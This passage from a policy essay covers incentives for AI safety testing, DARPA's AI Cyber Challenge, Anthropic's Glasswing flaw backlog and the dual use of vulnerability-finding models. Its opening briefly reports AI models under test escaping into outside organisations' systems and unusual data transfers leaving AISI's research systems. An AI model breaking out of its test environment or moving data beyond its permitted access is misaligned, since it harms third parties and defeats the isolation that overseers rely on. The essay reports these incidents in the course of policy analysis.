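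The organisations whose systems the models entered had not hired Irregular or agreed to the tests. They bore the same kind of externality that safety testing is supposed to reduce. Because four developers shared one supplier, a single mistake affected all of them, although a single correction could also help them all.

Bringing the tests inside government would not remove the risk. Britain's AISI detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Anyone who runs dangerous tests should have to let an outside specialist check beforehand that the test systems are isolated, and promptly report any escape to a public body as well as to the customer. These duties would make testing more expensive, but skipping them leaves third parties to bear the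 harm from an escape.

### Paying companies to want safety

Van den Heuvel and Popp conclude that governments should create demand for clean energy before they invest in start-ups. In their data, early public grants helped companies raise a first large round of venture capital, but those companies were no more likely than others to succeed afterwards. The ARPA-E winners' business results were also unremarkable.

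In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) proposes creating demand for AI safety with rewards instead of mandates. The rewards would include tax credits for safety research and for customers who use certified AI systems, advantages in government purchasing, and prestigious prizes. He thinks such measures could pass in the United States while there is little support for binding rules, and could produce the standards that later rules would need.

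Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. The companies already had plenty of money, but the law changed how they spent it. Arbel argues that AI developers similarly have the resources but put too little of them into safety. He cites OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to a safety team that he says received only 1% to 2%.

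An AI developer can more easily relabel its ordinary work as safety research. Arbel accepts that safety research is hard to tell from capability research and proposes audits. He also thinks companies would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert small subsidies. But a company doesn't need a scheme to claim a credit for work it already planned, such as training a chatbot to give answers that people prefer.

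The credit can cost the government far less if it covers only increases in safety spending. If a 20% credit leads a developer to raise its annual safety spending from $500 million to $550 million, the government pays $110 million for $50 million of extra work when the credit covers all safety spending, but $10 million when it covers only the increase. The narrower credit gives the same reward for each extra dollar, though companies could still inflate the increase by relabelling other work as safety.

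Arbel's credit for customers might take 10% off the price of certified AI services. Foreign developers would have a reason to meet American standards, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States subsidised efficient products. But if every leading model qualified, the credit would mostly make AI cheaper and increase its use. A government could avoid this by charging a fee on uncertified systems and using the money to reward certified ones, although the fee would be harder to pass into law.

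A government could help testing companies more directly by signing five-year contracts to buy evaluations and publishing the results, rather than only favouring developers with good safety records. The testers would have a customer that didn't build the models, which would make it easier for them to report bad news. Officials would still need enough expertise to avoid another Solyndra, so they should make part of the payment depend on whether a second team can reproduce the results.

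Insurance could create demand for AI safety testing without a subsidy. Consider an insurer that covers a hospital for $100 million of damage from its AI system. If testing halves the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 0.5%, the insurer saves $500,000 a year on average, so a $200,000 test is worth buying. Because the insurer pays the claims, it also has a reason to find out which testers are good. But insurers need claims data to set a sensible price, and major insurers have been reluctant to cover AI losses at all. They also wouldn't pay for tests to prevent damage above the policy limit, so insurance would do little about catastrophes.

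Arbel's own example, the seat belt, suggests how much rewards might achieve. Volvo made three-point belts standard in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design, which helped its reputation. Yet US law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and three-point belts took decades to become universal. Volvo showed that the belt worked and that some customers valued it, which made a rule easier to justify, but it could not make its competitors install the belt.

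## What have public programmes for defensive AI achieved?

Arbel proposes prizes, among other rewards, for AI safety, and the United States has already tried them for defensive technology. Between 2023 and 2025, its military research agency, DARPA, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. The entries worked and cost little to run. But AI has since become so good at finding flaws that software maintainers can't repair them fast enough.

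The contest focused on open-source software, which anyone may read, copy and change. Hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it, although volunteers maintain much of it. ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health research, joined in 2024 as cyberattacks on hospitals were rising. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the agency committed $20 million to prizes and to helping teams put their technology into use.

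### Finding, proving and repairing a flaw

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of the final and is based on a study of all seven systems' code and the organisers' records. The systems ran for about 143 hours and had 53 tasks. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. The organisers copied real open-source projects and planted new flaws in the copies, so that no language model could have seen the answers in its training data. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it.

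A typical flaw is a missing length check. Suppose a program sets aside room for a 32-character name but accepts longer ones. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully may be able to take over the computer.

A system could look for such a flaw in two ways. The older method, fuzzing, feeds the program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. The newer method uses a language model to read the code and pick out suspicious parts. Most teams combined them, because each makes up for a weakness of the other. If a program accepts only compressed files, for example, random changes to a file nearly always produce one it rejects. A language model can work out the format and write a short script that produces a valid file with the attack inside.

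The system then had to prove the flaw was real by submitting an input that triggered it, such as a 40-character name. The organisers could run this input themselves, so a false alarm earned no points.

A language model used the crash report to search the code for the cause, then proposed a repair, such as rejecting names longer than 32 characters. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the proof no longer worked and usually ran the project's own tests. If a check failed, the model tried again.

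The scoring favoured work that saves maintainers time:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Repair | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on a warning from another tool | 0.5 to 1 |
| Grouping the proof, repair and warning that belong to the same flaw | Up to 7, or as low as −7 if wrong |

Slow submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. The penalty for mistakes was mild. A system that was right half the time on a task lost 6% of its points for that task.

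DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million after the semifinal, and the top three later won another $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. To collect the money, teams had to publish their systems as open-source software.

### What the finalists found and fixed

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair. DARPA first gave these results as 77% and 61% of 70 planted flaws, then raised them to 86% and 68% after discovering that the organisers had planted only 63. The corrected article still gives 68% as the share of "identified" flaws that teams repaired, but that share is 80% (43 of 54).

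In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%, taking two hours on average, according to slides from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* by Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA. Better technology explains only part of the improvement, because the final had different flaws and bigger budgets. A new rule also gave teams credit for repairing flaws that their systems had not proved to exist.

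The totals combine the results of seven systems, so anyone who installed just one should expect lower numbers. Even the winner, Team Atlanta, had only about 31 repairs accepted, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with repairs for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with repairs for 12. Woeste counts 27 candidates in *Hack to the Future* and reports that independent engineers reproduced them all. But some software projects had already fixed the flaw, and others did not regard it as a security problem. The Apache POI project, for instance, warns users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so causing an error there doesn't count as a security problem.

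### What does $152 pay for?

DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of about $152 per successful task. On Carney's slides, a success can be a proof of a flaw, a repair, a verdict on a warning or a correct grouping, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, which implies about 2,360 successes at $152 each. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, after excluding duplicates. The $152 figure therefore seems to include many duplicates, as one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

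| Measure | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Running cost per success, as DARPA counts them | $152 |
| Running cost per accepted repair for Theori, the thriftiest team | $1,600 |
| Running cost of all seven teams per planted flaw repaired | $8,300 |
| Prize money per planted flaw repaired | $710,000 |

The last row uses the $30.5 million prize fund that Woeste reports. People can keep using the systems, so dividing the fund by the repairs made so far would overstate the cost of each one. If the systems repaired another 10,000 flaws, the prizes would come to about $3,000 per repair. That figure excludes the two years that teams spent on development, the cost of running the contest, and the time maintainers need to check each repair.

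### Why some systems did much better

Team Atlanta scored 393 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with 219, and the last team scored fewer than 10. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whether the systems kept running. One task, based on the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring much when they reached it or soon afterwards, probably because it overwhelmed their storage. The last-placed team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Theori would still have come second if organisers had not rejected more than two-thirds of its repairs.

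The researchers also tried simpler tools on the 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34 of them. Two basic repair agents, both using language models, fixed 36 between them. The researchers estimate that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models still clearly helped find flaws, because the finalists found 22 that fuzzing had missed. In 15 of these cases, the system already had information on which part of the code had changed.

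Several members of Team Atlanta co-wrote the study, and its finding that reliability decided the contest reflects well on their system, which kept running. However, some other teams have published accounts of their own crashes and software errors that support the finding.

Many repairs passed every automatic check but were still wrong, which is more worrying for users. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, wrote repairs that passed the checks for 53 flaws, but experts rejected 20 of those repairs. One stopped a crash but gave images the wrong colours at their edges. Others stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. The top two systems did better in the final, but 16% and 21% of their repairs were still wrong.

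Human review also costs more than running the model. The Claude Code experiment used about $120 of language-model time, but reviewing its repairs took a person a week.

### After the prizes

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real software. DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) describes payments in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw, well above DARPA's figure of $152 but within the range companies normally pay people who report flaws.

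Open-source maintainers have accepted much of the work. Woeste reports that the Fuzzing Brain team has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest, and that maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta has found 25, and maintainers have fixed nine. Some of these may be among the 83. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, now hosts two of the contest's tools.

Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies don't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some think their own staff are good enough, and others can't get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success working with the US health department on medical devices. The finalists' systems were also awkward to adopt at first because teams had built them for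 large cloud clusters, but Trail of Bits has released a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

### More flaws than anyone can repair

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Anthropic also searched open-source projects and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). A post on the Openwall security mailing list (2026) records the May figures.

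| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a repair | 97 | 629 |
| No known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Nobody had yet reviewed another 30,000 or so candidate flaws.

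The backlog is probably less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms, and Anthropic may not know of every repair. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A volunteer may reasonably leave a minor flaw for later.

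Some of the data are also hard to check. At the time of Garrity's review, Anthropic claimed 421 repairs on its dashboard but listed only 202 in its detailed ledger. It rarely updated the ledger, which may explain part of the difference. After the May update, the security expert Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The share of flaws repaired has since risen from 6% to 12%, which is still low.

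Other evidence also suggests that maintainers are overloaded. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for reporting flaws, paused its scheme for open-source software in March because flaws were being found faster than they were fixed, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

Organisations fix the flaws they find much faster when they own the code, because their engineers can change it without asking an outside volunteer. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

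OpenAI tries to give volunteers some of the same help. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes the Patch the Planet programme, in which maintainers set the priorities and security experts check each flaw and repair before sending it to the maintainers. The company's undated *Daybreak* page reports 1,885 possible issues in 65 projects, with 661 repairs written and 458 accepted. The accepted repairs amount to about 24% of the possible issues, compared with less than 2% for Anthropic's much larger list of candidates. The two companies may count issues differently and choose different projects, but paying experts to check flaws and repairs seems to help.

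A government that wants safer software should therefore spend any additional money on repairing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. It could pay maintainers directly, or hire engineers to test repairs for them. DARPA's scoring already favoured repair, awarding three times as many points for a repair as for proof of a vulnerability.

### What the subsidy added

Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge built their defensive systems on frontier AI. About 94% of their spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two companies and Google also each donated $350,000 in credits. A strict limit on frontier AI two years earlier would probably have made the finalists' systems worse.

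A limit today might do less harm to defenders, because they have yet to repair thousands of flaws that existing models have found. A better model won't give volunteers more hours to work on them, but it might write better repairs that need less checking.

Within a year, general models had also overtaken much of what the contest achieved. The finalists had found 83 flaws by March, while Anthropic's Glasswing found thousands. The comparison favours Anthropic, which had far more computing power and counts many unconfirmed flaws, but the finalists clearly lost their lead in discovery. In Britain, ARIA cancelled part of its programme when it expected general models to overtake that work too.

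Even without DARPA's help, AI companies would probably have built models that find software flaws, because the skill comes with being good at programming, which customers want. The prizes seem to have contributed more to the work around the models, as teams learned how to prove a flaw was real, test a repair and avoid sending maintainers duplicate reports. The finalist Trail of Bits went on to found Patch the Planet with OpenAI. The contest also changed experts' minds about AI. DARPA's Kathleen Fisher says many entrants had been sceptical of it and had expected traditional program analysis to win.

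Lower cost may be another lasting benefit. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching its code with Claude and find little of value. The finalists say their systems are much cheaper, but some sell competing services and none has published a controlled comparison.

Private funding for this work is now much larger than the prizes. OpenAI is offering $1 billion of subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and similar groups. As with other credits, this probably costs the company less than the stated value. A public programme could do more good by paying for what credits can't buy, such as an engineer to install the repairs at a small hospital.

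### The same tools can attack

An input that proves to a maintainer that a flaw exists also shows an attacker where to start. Turning a crash into control of a computer takes further work, but AI is getting better at that too. According to Anthropic, Britain's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. The simulations show that the model can link many steps together, but not how well it would do against an alert security team.

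OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it offers only to approved defenders, show how closely defensive and offensive uses are connected. The model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. It scored 39.5% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 26% for the ordinary model. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses fewer requests, so some of its advantage may not reflect greater skill.

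DARPA made the finalists publish their systems, so attackers can download them too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the systems to build attacks, but think the systems favour defenders because they also write repairs. They favour defenders only if somebody installs those repairs, and an attacker can ignore the part of the software that writes them.

### When does early access help?

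Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given flaw depends on how long users remain exposed to it:

days exposed = D + R + I − A − H

D is the time a defender takes to find the flaw, R is the time to repair it, and I is the time users take to install the repair. A is the time an attacker needs to find the flaw and build an attack, and H is the defender's head start. If the result is negative, users are safe before the attack is ready. The table uses 14 days for R, which is Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and invented numbers for the other variables.

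| Situation | D | R | I | A | H | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides search slowly | 30 | 14 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 64 |
| AI saves both sides 25 days of searching | 5 | 14 | 60 | 15 | 0 | 64 |
| The defender also starts 60 days early | 5 | 14 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 4 |
| As above, but users take a year to install the repair | 5 | 14 | 365 | 15 | 60 | 309 |

If attackers and defenders both search for flaws faster, the exposure stays the same, and the overall situation may get worse because more people become able to attack. A head start for defenders removes nearly all the exposure where users install fixes within two months, but it hardly helps a hospital whose old equipment takes a year to update. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of a head start, because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw in the old version.

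Early access therefore helps most when it goes to people who can change the code and quickly get updates to their users, as Mozilla can. It works only while attackers lack an equally good model. Glasswing's partners had about two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Either lead is long enough for a well-run company to repair its main products, but much shorter than the four years it would take to clear the open-source backlog.

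In the longer run, defenders have the advantage that they can search new code before releasing it, so users are never exposed to the flaws they find. Attackers can't do the same. Anthropic expects this to make software far more secure eventually, but warns of a dangerous period while flaws are found faster than they are fixed. The danger is hard to estimate because these programmes publish the number of flaws found and fixed rather than the number of attacks prevented.

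### Vaccines as a comparison

The same bottleneck is more severe in biological defence. In 2013, DARPA awarded the biotechnology company Moderna up to $25 million to develop drugs and vaccines based on messenger RNA, which instructs cells to make a chosen protein. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, Moderna designed its vaccine within days, but American regulators did not authorise it until December.

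Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of those eleven months. Operation Warp Speed, a US government programme that cost more than $10 billion, shortened the process by paying for factories and doses before the trials had finished. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. Meanwhile, governments relied heavily on restrictions such as closing schools and limiting gatherings.

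The DARPA contest's speed and low cost are unlikely to carry over to biology. A computer can test a software repair in minutes, and copying the repair costs almost nothing. A vaccine needs months of trials in people, and somebody has to make and deliver every dose. Governments can avoid part of this delay by installing or stockpiling air filters and protective masks in advance, because these can work against a germ that nobody has identified yet.

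The companies' credits for Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory may likewise speed up research, but they can't pay for trials, factories or stockpiles.
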